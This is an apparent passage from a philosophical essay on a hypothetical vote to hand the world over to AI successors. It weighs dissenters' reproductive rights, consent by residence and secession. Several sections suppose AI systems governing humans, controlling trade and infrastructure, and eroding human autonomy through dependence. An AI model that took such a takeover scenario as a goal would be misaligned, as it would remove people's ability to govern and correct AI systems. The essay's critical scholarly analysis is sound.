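Authorities who sterilise people against their will take away their procreative liberty, which the American legal scholar John Robertson (2008) defines in *Assisting Reproduction, Choosing Genes, and the Scope of Reproductive Freedom* as the freedom to decide whether to have children without state interference. Supporters of replacement need this liberty as much as dissenters do, since it also entitles them to stay childless when their neighbours beg them to have children.

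Robertson treats procreative liberty as a presumptive right, one that holds unless weighty enough interests oppose it. He mostly has fertility treatment and genetic selection in mind, and doubts that worries about inequality or the commercialisation of childbirth could justify banning them. Supporters of replacement would appeal to a much larger interest than these.

### Being left alone and getting help

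The liberty Robertson defends doesn't oblige a government to pay for fertility treatment. In *Free to Decide*, Johnson objects that Robertson calls reproduction a matter of basic dignity but worries only about government interference. Poverty, disability or distance from a clinic, she argues, can prevent people from having children just as effectively. She defends a moral right to support, based on Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's capabilities approach, which focuses on what people are actually able to do. *Reproductive Rights without Resources or Recourse* (2017) makes a similar case for a legal right in the United States, where the existing right only forbids the government from putting unjustified obstacles in the way.

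The difference between Robertson's definition and Johnson's view could matter a great deal to the last parents. Suppose that nearly everyone stops having children, and within thirty years the maternity wards have closed and the paediatricians have retired. Nobody has interfered with a woman who wants a baby, but she may have to give birth without a midwife. She has lost no liberty on Robertson's definition, but on Johnson's view whoever governs owes her a midwife. That seems a modest request if AI successors could run a maternity ward at little cost. Even Johnson's right wouldn't entitle her to a willing partner, or require other people to have children so that hers has classmates.

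### Why a voluntary scheme needs almost everybody

Shiller would leave dissenters at least free from interference. He writes that a right to reproductive autonomy "may grant us final moral license" to choose what kind of children to have, and nothing he proposes would violate such a right. But humanity would come to the gradual, voluntary end he has in mind only if practically everyone cooperated.

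Suppose that 0.1% of eight billion people refuse to stop having children. That is eight million people, and their women average four children each. Where few children die young, a population holds steady at about 2.1 children per woman, so each generation of refusers is 4/2.1, or about 1.9, times as large as the last. To get back to eight billion they must multiply a thousandfold:

(4/2.1)ⁿ = 1,000, so n ≈ 10.7.

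At 28 years to a generation, that takes about 300 years.

This assumes that the refusers have the same mix of ages and sexes as an ordinary population, that they can find one another, that nobody joins them from outside, and that they have enough land, food and medicine. The most doubtful assumption is that their descendants keep their parents' habits for eleven generations. The table therefore covers cases in which only some of the children keep those habits and the rest have no children.

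| Refusers at the start | Children per woman | Share of children who keep the habit | Growth per generation | Time until there are eight billion refusers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4 | All | 1.90 | 300 years |
| One in a million | 4 | All | 1.90 | 600 years |
| 0.1% | 3 | All | 1.43 | 540 years |
| 0.1% | 4 | 80% | 1.52 | 460 years |
| 0.1% | 4 | 60% | 1.14 | 1,450 years |
| 0.1% | 4 | 50% | 0.95 | Never |

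Making refusal a thousand times rarer would delay the refusers in refilling the planet by only another 300 years. Their children's choices matter far more, because the community shrinks if fewer than about 53% of them also refuse. The refusers could also defeat the plan without refilling the planet. If they averaged 2.1 children, a community of eight million would stay that size indefinitely, which is easily enough people for a lasting population.

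Supporters could hope that nearly half of each generation would give up having children. Birth rates have fallen in most countries as people became richer, but families usually went from having many children to having one or two, and much less often to having none. Some communities also resist this change. The Amish of North America grew from roughly 5,000 in 1900 to about 400,000 now, mostly because they have large families and most of their children stay in the community.

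Differences between communities make conversion even harder. Imagine that half of the refusers live in communities where 90% of children keep the habit of having children, and half in communities where 40% do. After ten generations, people in the first kind of community would outnumber those in the second by more than 3,000 to one. Those who were persuaded to stop would leave no descendants, so the people left would come from families that had resisted persuasion.

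In *Antinatalism, Extinction, and the End of Procreative Self-Corruption*, Häyry and Sukenick find voluntary extinction acceptable. They argue that having children gives people's lives meaning only because adults manipulate them into thinking so before they can form their own ideas. If they are right, a more honest upbringing might lead fewer people to want children. But dissenters would be raising their own children, and a school that tried to talk those children out of parenthood could also be accused of manipulating them.

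David Benatar, a philosopher who wants humanity to die out, concedes in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that in a democracy, people committed to having no children could never prevail in the long run over people committed to having them. A century after the world vote, nearly all of the 5.4 billion supporters would be dead. Almost every human alive would have parents or grandparents who had declined to go along with the plan, and they might well reject it in a second vote.

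Knutsson (2022) remarks that childlessness on the scale needed for extinction might be considered unrealistic. He is writing about extinction without successors, and artificial companions might lead many more people to go without children. But extinction would still require practically everyone to do so. Anyone planning to end humanity this way must therefore accept partial replacement, wait indefinitely for every dissenter to change their mind, or use force.

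### Whether a limit of one could become a limit of zero

Some philosophers think that governments may restrict births. Sarah Conly (2016), in *One child*, argues that a couple has no right to more than one child when population growth threatens serious harm. She considers two possible grounds for a right to more. The first is need. People have a right to food because nobody can live decently while starving, but this doesn't give them a right to lobster and champagne. Similarly, a family with one child is still a family. The second is autonomy, the claim to live by one's own values, which does not include a right to do devastating harm. Conly expected a world of 11.2 billion people, the United Nations' forecast for 2100 at the time, to be that harmful.

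Conly's argument about need comes close to implying that people have no right to even one child. She grants for the sake of argument that most people need a child to have a decent life, but she doubts it, because so many childless people flourish. A year earlier, in *Overpopulation and the Right to Childbearing*, Conly (2015) had based the claim to a first child on equality instead. Since "we do want the human race to continue", and there is no reason to let only some groups have children, everyone has a claim to one.

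After a 90% vote for replacement, it would be unclear whom Conly's "we" refers to. If it means the majority, the claim to a first child ends with the vote, though a right that disappears when most people change their minds is hardly a right. If it means whoever wants humanity to continue, the 600 million dissenters keep their claim, and reserving it for a few of them would violate equality. Conly didn't have to choose between these readings, because she could assume that nearly everyone wanted humanity to continue. A defender of the dissenters would do better to base a woman's claim to have a child on her own body and life than on anyone's hopes for the species.

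Conly's reasons for limiting autonomy fall well short of justifying a ban on having children. She writes that the limit on autonomy does not require people to promote the welfare of others, only to avoid harming them too severely. A baby born when only eight million people remain causes no water shortage. The baby does use land and energy that could have supported more successors, but forbidding the birth for that reason would require Shiller's duty to benefit the future, which Conly leaves out.

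Supporters of replacement could point to one of Conly's examples. She imagines a pregnancy that would somehow bring lasting world peace when nothing else could, and thinks the woman would typically have no right to an abortion. If a large enough benefit can cancel the right to end a pregnancy, perhaps it can also cancel the right to begin one. Conly doubts that many such cases would ever arise, but the example suggests that her theory protects the right to have a first child less firmly than her remarks about harm imply.

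Even if it were wrong to have a first child, Conly's views on enforcement would make a limit of zero unworkable. She rules out forced abortion and sterilisation. If the only way to stop someone from crossing a distant corner of your field is to shoot him, she writes, you may not shoot him, even though he has no right to be there. She proposes education, better access to contraception, tax penalties, and fines on a sliding scale so that they don't fall hardest on the poor. She accepts that some parents would pay the fine and have another child, just as governments accept that they won't prevent every theft. A climate policy achieves most of its purpose if 95% of people follow it, but a ban on births with the same compliance would not end humanity, because the other 5% would still have descendants.

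A one-child limit could end humanity if it were permanent, so anyone who votes for one should ask when it ends. Conly would lift hers once the population reached a sustainable size, and let couples return to an average of two children. If nobody ever lifted it and everyone obeyed, each generation would be less than half as large as the one before, and eight billion people would dwindle to none in about 31 generations, or 860 years. This would be the slow decline that Shiller describes, and it would never deny any couple a first child.

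*Beyond the one-child policy*, a reply to Conly, argues that there are many better ways to deal with population growth. But Conly's reasoning could be useful after a partial replacement. If dissenters shared a planet with conscious successors and averaged four children, they would eventually crowd the successors, who could fairly ask them to stop at about two. The limit would be meant to prevent harm to minds that already exist, and humanity would survive it.

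### Whether harm to the child could justify force

Benatar's argument does lead to an ideal human population of zero. He argues that the good things in life benefit people who exist, but someone who never exists isn't deprived by missing them. Everyone who exists suffers pain, frustration and death, which never existing would have spared them. He concludes that, for the child, being born brings serious harm and has no advantage over never existing. People therefore have a duty not to have children, in his view, and humanity should go extinct sooner rather than later.

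Most people say they are glad to be alive. Benatar replies that people adapt to bad circumstances, and that nobody would accept a slave's contentment as a justification for slavery. But we can distrust the contented slave because we know what free people have that she lacks, whereas nobody can report on what it is like never to have existed. Her contentment also counts for little only because there is a strong independent case against slavery, and Benatar's case against birth is much more disputed.

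Benatar's argument would also be an odd one for replacement, because he applies it to every being that can have experiences. On his view, creating a conscious digital mind would harm that mind too. A follower of Benatar could vote for replacement by ending births only if the successors felt nothing, while Shiller wants successors whose lives are full of joy. Both might vote yes even though each would consider the other's preferred future a disaster.

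Benatar expects the last generation to suffer badly, with no younger people to grow food, run hospitals or bury the dead. He therefore considers whether a few more births might be acceptable while the population falls, for example at 75% of the replacement rate. If unfeeling machines did this work, much of the justification for those births would disappear, although the last people would still have no human future to hope for.

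Benatar distinguishes *killing-extinction*, in which a species ends because its members are killed, from *dying-extinction*, in which they die naturally and nobody replaces them. Killing-extinction cuts lives short, and it is wrong when humans do the killing without a proper justification. This is a good reason to treat replacement by killing differently from replacement by ending births. But the distinction does not separate a voluntary end to births from a compulsory one, since a government that sterilised everyone by force would also cause dying-extinction.

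Benatar's view of compulsion depends on a distinction between moral and legal rights. If having children is wrong, nobody has a moral right to do it, but the law may still have to allow it. Alexander (2023), in *What Is Anti-Natalism?*, compares this with adultery, which most people consider wrong but don't want to make a crime.

Benatar supports a legal right to have children, in the world as it is, because of what enforcing a ban would involve. The police would have to find out who was pregnant and whether she had conceived on purpose, and doctors would have to perform abortions on women they had physically restrained. Other women would give birth in secret, and more of them would fall ill or die. Benatar doesn't think autonomy is enough to support the right, because the presumption in favour of letting people have children gives way when the harm is great enough, and on his view every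 birth is that harmful.

He then asks what would happen if a government could put a safe contraceptive in the drinking water without anyone knowing. This would remove the problems of enforcement, and he admits that the case troubles his liberal instincts. The best defence he can find for a legal right to have children is that reasonable people still disagree about whether being born is a harm. If it became unreasonable to deny that it is, he thinks the right would be open to question, though he expects governments to keep it long afterwards.

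AI successors could make the gentle version realistic, since they might run the water supply and monitor everyone's health. Dissenters would then have to rely on the claim that their disagreement is reasonable. A 90% vote against them would not defeat that claim, because Benatar denies that the number of people who hold a view shows whether it is reasonable. Large majorities have been wrong about slavery, for example. He also says he can't call his opponents unreasonable until his argument has faced the best objections. He therefore doesn't justify compulsion now, but dissenters could lose this protection if his argument survives those objections.

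A firmer objection is that secretly giving a woman contraceptives does something to her body that she would refuse, in order to protect a child she might have had. Police may restrain a man who is about to hit a child, because there is a child to protect. When the contraceptives work, the government has protected no one, because the child never exists.

### What the law forbids

American courts have considered compulsory sterilisation only on a small scale. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court upheld a law for sterilising people whom the state judged mentally defective. It reasoned that a country which may call on its best citizens for their lives may demand lesser sacrifices from others. Robertson notes that the Court has never overruled the decision, though he suspects it would decide differently today. Supporters of compulsion could extend this reasoning to argue that a state which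 may send young people to die in war may also require them to remain childless. But a conscript, like Locke's soldier, risks her life to protect a society that will continue, whereas a ban on all births would end human society.

The U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942), striking down a law that allowed Oklahoma to sterilise people convicted of certain crimes three times. Jack Skinner had stolen chickens once and committed armed robbery twice. The Court called having offspring a right "basic to the perpetuation of a race". But it based its decision on equality, because the law covered chicken thieves and exempted embezzlers, and that objection would not apply to a law that sterilised everyone.

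Dissenters would have to rely on the Court's broader statements. Open Casebook summarises the case as treating procreation as a fundamental right that calls for strict scrutiny, under which a government must show that its law serves a compelling purpose and restricts people no more than necessary. A government ending births would have to persuade judges that ending the population it governs is such a purpose. The Court's remark about perpetuating the race has the same weakness as Conly's "we", because a majority might no longer want to perpetuate it. But the Court also said that a sterilised man is permanently deprived of a basic liberty, which is true whatever happens to everyone else.

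The United Nations' 1948 Genocide Convention defines genocide as any of five kinds of act committed with intent to destroy, in whole or in part, a national, ethnical, racial or religious group "as such". One of the five is "imposing measures intended to prevent births within the group". The word "imposing" excludes a person's own choice not to have children. Compulsory sterilisation is plainly such a measure, but a worldwide programme of it would be genocide under the Convention only if it was intended to destroy one of these kinds of group as such, in whole or in part.

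Humanity as a whole doesn't fit the list well. It is not a nation or a religion, and the drafters had in mind one part of humanity destroying another. A prosecutor could answer that humanity consists of such groups, and that anyone who intends to end all human births intends to end the Danes, the Yoruba and the Sikhs. The defence would argue from the words "as such" that the planners wanted no more Danish children only because they wanted no more children of any kind. No court has had to decide this. Criminal courts are rightly reluctant to stretch a definition, even to avoid the absurd result that a government could escape the charge by destroying every group instead of one.

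In practice, the clause could fit better than this suggests. If 99.9% of people cooperated, planners would need force only against the rest. Many of the refusers would probably belong to religious communities with large families, or to particular peoples determined to survive. Sterilising one of those communities to end it would come much closer to the Convention's definition. The clause would offer less protection to dissenters with nothing in common except their vote, because the drafters left out political groups.

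They could turn to the 1998 Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, which lists enforced sterilisation as a crime against humanity when it is part of a widespread or systematic attack on any civilian population. The victims don't have to belong to a particular kind of group. The contraceptive in the drinking water would be a harder case, because the court's definition of the crime excludes birth control whose effect is not permanent in practice. But if a government kept adding it until the last woman was too old to have children, the effect would be permanent for every woman.

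## When staying in a succeeding society counts as consent

Supporters of replacement could rely on an open border instead of force. Suppose that after a handover, AI systems govern well, and anyone who dislikes living under them may leave for a territory governed by humans. Ten years later, nearly all of the 600 million people who voted no still live under AI rule. Supporters would say that these people have accepted it, since otherwise they would have left.

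Staying would be tacit consent, which others infer from a person's conduct when she has not agreed in words. If the inference works, people give by staying the waivers that the vote did not obtain.

### Locke's lodger and Hume's passenger

Locke thought that only a person's own consent could make him subject to a government, yet few people have ever expressly given it. In section 119 of his *Second Treatise of Government*, he answered that anyone who owns or uses any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to obey its laws for as long as he does so. Owning land, taking a room for a week or travelling on the highway is enough.

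Locke's idea of tacit consent gives supporters less than they need. He held that a landowner who has consented only tacitly may give up the land and join another commonwealth or found one on unpossessed land. In his view, only express agreement makes someone a permanent member, and foreigners can live quietly under a country's laws all their lives without becoming members. On this account, a dissenter who stays under AI rule has to obey its laws while she is there, but she has not permanently given up her share in government. To leave, she would also need unpossessed land, which is harder to find now than it was in 1690.

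Hume, in *Of the Original Contract*, argued against inferring consent from staying. He wrote that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave his country. Hume compared this inference to saying that a man freely consents to a captain's rule by staying on a ship, when he was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he left. Hume added that people can consent by staying only if they believe the matter depends on their choice. Most people believe they owe allegiance by birth, so he thought it absurd to infer from their staying a choice they deny making. The truest case of such consent he could find was a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its laws.

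Unlike the sleeping man or the foreigner, dissenters resemble passengers who boarded under one captain and were outvoted when the others chose to replace him in mid-ocean. They know that they had a choice, but like the sleeping man, they can leave only by jumping into the ocean. Leaving may not free dissenters from the new society. Hume remarked that if people settled an uninhabited region, their old prince would still claim them as subjects, and Sharp likewise distinguishes a right to leave a territory from a right to end one's political obligations. If AI systems controlled the world's trade and airspace, a dissenter could cross the border and still be largely in their power.

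Hume called consent the best foundation a government could have, but thought that hardly any government had it, so their authority must have other foundations. Supporters of AI rule could fairly say that an AI government without tacit consent would be no worse off than most human ones. But they would then have to defend AI rule on its merits and stop claiming that the dissenters had agreed to it.

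### What silence has to show

Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, describes a chairman who moves next week's board meeting to Tuesday at eight and asks whether anyone objects. Nobody speaks, and so everyone has consented. Simmons thinks that silence counts as consent only under five conditions:

1. The situation clearly calls for consent, and the person knows it.
2. She has a reasonable period in which to object, and knows how to do so.
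3. She knows when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting does not have extremely bad consequences for her.

If the chairman had asked objectors to cut off an arm at the elbow, their silence would have meant nothing.

A government could meet the first three conditions by writing to everyone. The other two are harder to meet, because people who leave can't take their home, family and friends with them. In Plato's *Crito*, the Laws of Athens tell Socrates that any adult who disliked the city was free to take his property and go. Simmons thinks that emigration may still be a disaster for most people, even if a small one, and doubts that any formal procedure could get round this. He quotes the political theorist Joseph Tussman, who argued that an unpleasant alternative does not make a deliberate choice involuntary. Simmons accepts that staying might be voluntary, but doubts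 that this is enough to make it a sign of consent.

The dissenters also have a simpler answer: they were not silent. They were asked for objections and voted no. A board member who objects to meeting on Tuesday but attends anyway has complied, but the secretary has no grounds to record that she changed her mind. *Tacit Consent and Political Legitimacy* (Cíbik 2022) defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent and leaves residence out of the definition. On that view, people who have just voted no clearly do not consent, though this might be less clear after thirty years without a protest.

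A dissenter who uses the AI government's roads and hospitals may still owe it something. Simmons suggests that Locke mistook duties of fairness or gratitude for consent. Such duties could require her to obey traffic laws or pay for her treatment, but owing them does not mean she has consented to the AI's rule.

Puryear (2019), in *Consent by Residence*, defends something close to Locke's view. He argues that a person can consent without intending to. He once entered a port terminal in Barbados past a sign saying that anyone who entered consented to inspection, and he thinks he consented even though he only wanted to reach the town. He also argues that a person can consent without knowing it, if she could reasonably be expected to know what her conduct meant. To show that staying can be voluntary even when leaving is impossible, he borrows Locke's example of a man who wakes in a locked room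 with a friend he has longed to see, and stays willingly.

Puryear thinks most people in liberal democracies are like this man. He guesses that fewer than 10% of people in the United States would rather leave and can't, and he grants that those people do not consent by staying. His argument therefore applies to a dissenter who voted no and then found that she liked AI rule, as many might after ten good years, but not to one who would leave if she could.

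How much anyone can infer from staying also depends on what the person is supposed to have given up. In another of Puryear's examples, a host announces that guests who stay past ten o'clock agree to help pay for the cleaning. A guest who hears this and loses track of time still owes the money. But if the host had announced that anyone who stayed past ten agreed to die, nobody would think that a guest still there at half past ten had waived her right to life. Residence is too vague a sign of consent to something so serious. Permanently giving up self-government is less serious than dying, but it is more like dying than like paying a cleaning bill, because it can't be undone.

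### Beran's right to secede

In *The Consent Theory of Political Obligation* (1987), Harry Beran tried to rescue consent theory by proposing reforms that would let people really refuse membership in the state. Under his proposal, which Klosko (1991) discusses in *Reformist Consent and Political Obligation*, adults who refused could emigrate or move to a "dissenters' territory". A minority concentrated in one region could secede if most people in that region wanted to.

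Secession meets one of Simmons's worries better than emigration does, because people who secede keep their homes and neighbours. But it only helps dissenters who live near one another. If they made up 10% of every town, they would have no majority anywhere, so no region could secede. If half of them instead lived in regions where dissenters were 60% of adults, those regions would contain 300 million dissenters and 200 million supporters of AI rule. Secession would then leave the 200 million supporters under a government they had not chosen and do nothing for the other 300 million dissenters. Beran's principle lets the new minorities secede in turn, but he did not think it worth exploring secession by single families or individuals. Klosko adds that a dissenter must also be willing to accept the government her region sets up, and people who agree about AI may disagree about how to be governed.

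Beran also argued that a hard choice can still produce a binding promise. A patient who will die without treatment must keep her promise to follow the hospital's rules, even if she dislikes them. Klosko agrees, but only because the hospital did not make her ill. If the hospital's agent had infected her to get her to sign over half her income for life, her promise would be void. Klosko's condition, which he calls *independence*, is that whoever receives the promise must not have created the predicament in order to obtain it. He thinks a state that tells an eighteen-year-old to consent or leave fails this test, because she was in no difficulty until the state made its demand.

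By this standard, whether staying counts as consent depends heavily on how the handover happened. If human governments had collapsed for unrelated reasons and an AI-run city took in the refugees, their agreement to its rules would resemble the patient's. If supporters dissolved the dissenters' governments and then told them to accept AI rule or leave, staying would count for little as consent. Klosko would probably not excuse the supporters even if they had dissolved those governments for other reasons, without thinking about consent, because he thinks even a loose connection between causing a predicament and benefiting from it matters.

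### Three offers

The political philosopher Serena Olsaretti judges whether a choice is voluntary without asking who caused the predicament. On her test, a choice is not voluntary if the person makes it because she believes she has no acceptable alternative. Bornschein (2022), in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?*, explains that whether an alternative is acceptable is a matter of fact, so one that deprives her of food or shelter is unacceptable whatever she thinks of it. Colburn (2008), in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, retells two of Olsaretti's examples. Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert. She is free to leave, since nobody would stop her, but she stays involuntarily because she would die on the way. Wendy lives contentedly inside a fence that nobody can cross. She is not free to leave, but she stays voluntarily because the fence is not her reason for staying.

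Suppose the AI government offers dissenters a life of poverty outside. If that means hunger, anyone who stays to avoid it is in Daisy's position. If it means only being much poorer than people under AI rule, staying can count as consent, because Colburn judges each alternative on its own merits. An ordinary Portuguese family's life today wouldn't become unacceptable if households across the border grew a hundred times richer. This seems fair to supporters, who should not have to make their society worse before anyone can consent to it. But the same life might be unacceptable to a woman whose cancer only the AI hospitals can treat, even if her healthy neighbour would find it acceptable.

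An offer to leave without one's family is harder to assess. Colburn counts harm both to the chooser and to people whose well-being she treats as her own. On that basis, a mother who would have to leave her six-year-old behind has no acceptable alternative to staying, but a man who would have to leave his adult brother probably does. Millions of migrants have left brothers behind to earn more, though most expected to visit.

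If the offer is a place in an equally good human society, staying counts as voluntary under Olsaretti's test, and the case for tacit consent is at its strongest, though still incomplete. A nurse may turn down the offer because her patients need her. She still stays voluntarily, because Colburn excludes moral reasons from the test, since otherwise nobody would ever do her duty voluntarily. Yet she may reject AI rule as firmly as ever. Olsaretti (2008), in a reply to Colburn also called *The Concept of Voluntariness*, treats voluntariness as a necessary condition for holding people responsible for their choices, but does not say that it is enough to show consent.

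The test also depends on why each person stayed, which censuses don't record. Suppose two neighbours would both face hunger if they left. One stays because of the hunger, and the other would have stayed anyway, so only the second stays voluntarily. If the government asked them, it would have their express answers and would no longer need to infer consent from the fact that they stayed.

Critics think the test voids too many agreements. Bornschein argues that it would make contracts with extremely poor people unenforceable, which would make it much harder for them to escape poverty. De Jasay, in *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, complains that on Olsaretti's account people can be forced into things without anyone forcing them. The case of the hospital patient supports these critics, since her promise to follow the rules seems binding even though her alternative was death.

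Olsaretti's partial answer, which Bornschein quotes, compares a guide who leads a lost traveller out of the desert with one who will do so only if the traveller agrees to work for ten years at subsistence wages. Neither traveller has an alternative, but the second guide's terms exploit this. An AI government could take in hungry people and expect them to obey its laws while they stayed, without exploiting their need. If it demanded that they give up self-government forever in return for food, it would be acting like the second guide.

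### Who makes leaving expensive

In *Culture and Equality* (2001), Brian Barry divided the costs of leaving a group, mainly a religious or cultural one, into three kinds. *Intrinsic* costs come from no longer belonging, as when a former Catholic loses the sacraments, and no government can make up for them. *Associative* costs come from other people doing what they have a right to do, as when they stop inviting her to dinner. *External* costs are penalties that the group has no right to impose. If an employer sacks a woman for leaving his church, the state should stop him or make sure she is compensated.

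A woman who leaves an AI-governed society might lose the company of artificial minds she has grown up with, which is an intrinsic cost. Her husband might refuse to come, which is an associative cost. The government might also impose external costs by confiscating her savings or forbidding her to take her daughter. Supporters can fairly say that they did not cause her husband's refusal, but they are accountable for the external costs.

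Barry's division is a good guide to what a society owes people who leave. It is less useful for deciding whether those who stay have consented, because a husband's refusal can keep a woman at home as effectively as the confiscation of her bank account. She may not have consented to stay even if the society has treated her justly.

Susan Moller Okin made a related point about girls and women in patriarchal communities in *"Mistresses of Their Own Destiny"* (2002). A community that gives girls little schooling, marries them off young and brings them up to obey gives them strong reasons to leave but few means of doing so. Those who most need to leave are therefore often the least able to. If officials measured discontent by the number who left, they would find the least discontent among the people with the worst grievances.

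Dependence on AI could have the same effect without any cruelty. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines AI systems that act in humanity's best interests and make better decisions than people do. As people hand over more of their decisions, they lose the ability to make them, along with some of their ability to think critically and look after one another. He compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a guardian takes charge of someone who cannot manage her own affairs. Krook also holds that no reward could make up for this loss of autonomy. Many contented people would dispute that, but his prediction about skills is enough to weaken the argument from staying. If the prediction is right, leaving gets harder every year, so staying for a thirtieth year is weaker evidence of consent than staying for the first. A woman who has forgotten how to farm, nurse or run a meeting is in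 much the same position as Hume's passenger, even though she joined the society knowingly.

### More dissenters than places

So far, every dissenter who wanted a place outside has had one. In *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983), G. A. Cohen considered a case with too few places. He imagined ten people in a locked room with one key and a door that lets only one person out. Nobody picks up the key. Each of them is free to leave, since none of the others would interfere, but only as long as the others don't use the same freedom. Cohen called this collective unfreedom, because the ten cannot all leave. He had in mind workers, any one of whom might be able to save up and open a shop, though the economy has no room for all of them to do it.

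Suppose the human territory has 60 million places for 600 million dissenters, and only 40 million apply. Supporters can truthfully tell any one of the 560 million who stayed that she could have had a place. But they can't say that the dissenters as a group accepted AI rule, because at least 540 million would have had to stay even if everyone had wanted to leave.

Some of the people who didn't apply may have been happy where they were. Others may have expected ten applicants for every place and seen no point in selling their house for a one-in-ten chance. In Cohen's room, too, people might not try the key because each wrongly expects the others to get in the way. Some dissenters might refuse to leave while most of the others are unable to, and two sisters might each be waiting for the other to apply.

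If all 600 million had applied and the government had drawn lots, 540 million people would have stayed after asking to leave, and nobody could call that consent. It would be strange to say that the same people, with the same opinions, had consented merely because they expected to lose the draw and didn't apply. The objection is weaker if the government promises to add places whenever they run short, and does so. If places then went unfilled for years, and leaving was otherwise easy, we could reasonably conclude that most of those who stayed preferred to.

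### Children who never arrived

A child born under AI rule neither voted on it nor moved there. Locke insisted that her parents could not consent for her. He held that a child is born a subject of no government and may choose one on reaching the age of discretion. He thought that because people come of age one at a time, nobody notices them consenting, and they wrongly conclude that they were subjects by birth. But he allowed a father to attach conditions to the land he leaves, so that a son who wants the land must accept the government that comes with it. If AI systems owned or managed nearly everything a young person needed, that exception could leave her little choice about whether to accept their rule.

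Hume imagined generations that replaced one another all at once, as silkworms and butterflies do, so that each could choose its own government. But because people are born and die every hour, he thought newcomers must mostly conform to the constitution they find for government to be stable. This is a sensible reason for an eighteen-year-old to obey laws she did not make. It is more persuasive if she can later help change them, which she could do in a democracy but not after a handover to AI.

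Suppose that on her eighteenth birthday the government offers her a place in an equally good human society and the fare to get there, and she stays. Puryear would say that she stays voluntarily if she wants to stay, unless brainwashing produced that wish. By brainwashing he means manipulation that bypasses a person's reason, and he doesn't think that teaching children to pledge allegiance and revere their country qualifies. Growing up with a patient and affectionate AI tutor might involve less indoctrination than attending many ordinary schools.

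Someone who has only known AI rule and decides to stay has probably chosen as freely as a French eighteen-year-old who stays in France. But few people would say that the eighteen-year-old had consented to the French constitution by staying, and the eighteen-year-old has at least seen people govern themselves. The person who has only known AI rule may find human politics as foreign as Hume's peasant found another country's language and manners. She might turn down an equally good human-run society because she cannot picture living in it.

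Dissenters who leave put their own children in a similar position. A girl whose parents take her to the human territory at the age of two did not choose to live there. If at eighteen she wants to live under AI rule but lacks the money and schooling to leave, her staying is not evidence that she shares her parents' views.

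## Ways for dissenters to live on alongside AI successors

If dissenters had a human territory worth moving to, the world might not need to vote on replacement. The 5.4 billion people who want to make way for AI could do so, and the 600 million who don't could carry on. Each person would decide only about her own life, so nobody would need a veto over anyone else. Partial replacement could allow roughly this, but people would still have to make one decision collectively, which is who keeps the peace between the two societies.

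### One vote or many choices

Nozick ended *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* with a "framework for utopia". He thought people differ too much for any one society to suit them all, and asked readers to imagine Picasso, Moses, Buddha and Frank Sinatra living in the same one. In his framework, people may start whatever communities they like, persuade others to join, and leave the ones they dislike. A community may be as strict as its members accept, but nobody may force outsiders to join.

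Nozick sorted utopians by what they want for other people. Imperialists would force everyone into one pattern of life, and missionaries would persuade everyone but force no one. Existential utopians only want their pattern to exist somewhere, for those who choose it. Shiller is close to being a missionary, since he wants humanity as a whole to step aside but doesn't justify forcing it to. A supporter who would sterilise the last refusers is an imperialist. So is a dissenter who would forbid successors everywhere merely because she finds the idea repugnant. But if she would forbid them because she fears they will overrun her community, she is asking for protection from invasion, which Nozick's framework is supposed to provide.

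Nozick noted that telling a community's member to leave if she dislikes it is harsher than telling an outsider not to join, because the member already has friends and a home there. He considered a law requiring communities that change their character to compensate their members, who could use the money to leave. He decided the law was unnecessary because people could write compensation into their contracts when they joined. People are born on Earth without signing such a contract, so dissenters would need the law. Supporters of replacement would be changing a world that dissenters already live in, and they should at least pay for dissenters to move.

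Bader points out in *The framework for utopia* that Nozick's framework can satisfy everyone's wishes about their own community, but not their wishes about other communities or the framework itself, because those conflict. People can choose their community but not the framework around it. Nozick wanted a central authority to stop communities from seizing one another, settle their disputes and enforce the right to leave, but he said he had nothing special to add about how to control it. This omission is serious when one community consists of minds far more powerful than the others. If AI systems run the central authority, humans have already handed over the power to decide whether their territory survives.

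In *The Liberal Archipelago*, the political theorist Chandran Kukathas describes a free society as a group of islands with competing and overlapping jurisdictions and no hierarchy of authorities. Fagan explains in *Escaping the Cultural Context of Human Rights* that Kukathas asks who should have authority and leaves open which ideals they should promote. Communities need not be liberal, as long as they let their members leave. Norton (2021) observes in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* that most liberals think free association and exit are necessary, but Kukathas is unusual in thinking them sufficient. On this view, a human island could ban AI or keep customs that the successors considered backward.

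Kukathas (2009), in *Two constructions of libertarianism*, calls such an arrangement a Federation of Liberty. He prefers it to a Union of Liberty, which could become a strong authority with little respect for dissenting moral traditions. AI guardians who entered the human territory to reform its schools would be running a Union, even if they meant well.

A right to exit may not be enough, though. Baccarini and Perhat, in *Living According to Conscience*, share Kukathas's wish to protect freedom of conscience but argue that his theory doesn't do so adequately. Exit can also be blocked without anyone breaking a rule. Crooked Timber's *Thinking About Groups* (2017) imagines an association whose members shun one family and anyone who refuses to join in. Each member only exercises a freedom that everyone has, yet the result resembles apartheid. Successors who owned the ships, satellites and chip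 factories could do the same to a human community by declining to deal with it. Dissenters would therefore need guaranteed passage and trade as well as a promise that nobody will attack them.

### Seceding from a world that votes yes

Dissenters might prefer to secede and keep the land they live on. The philosopher Allen Buchanan treats secession as a remedy for grave injustice, so a group may secede if its state has done it such an injustice, such as violating its members' basic rights on a large scale or unjustly annexing its territory. Choice theories, like Beran's, require no grievance. In Christopher Wellman's version, a group may secede if both the new state and the remainder of the old one could keep order and protect people's rights.

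Both kinds of theory would let dissenters secede from a state that was killing or sterilising them. They differ over a peaceful handover, where a remedial right would depend on whether dissenters had suffered a grave injustice. Dissenters would say that permanently losing self-government is one, while supporters would reply that well-governed people have no grievance. A remedial right could also come too late, because dissenters who had to wait until AI rulers mistreated them would then have to break away from rulers who were hostile and stronger than they were.

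Allen Buchanan has good reasons for being strict about secession in ordinary politics. A region that may leave at will can threaten to do so whenever it is outvoted, and a state that fears secession has a motive to deny its minorities any self-government. But the threat would give dissenters little leverage over successors who could manage without them. For that reason, and because a handover is permanent, a choice theory seems the better guide, at least before the handover. It still only helps dissenters who live close together, and a small community might need AI help to meet Wellman's condition.

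### Letting the successors leave

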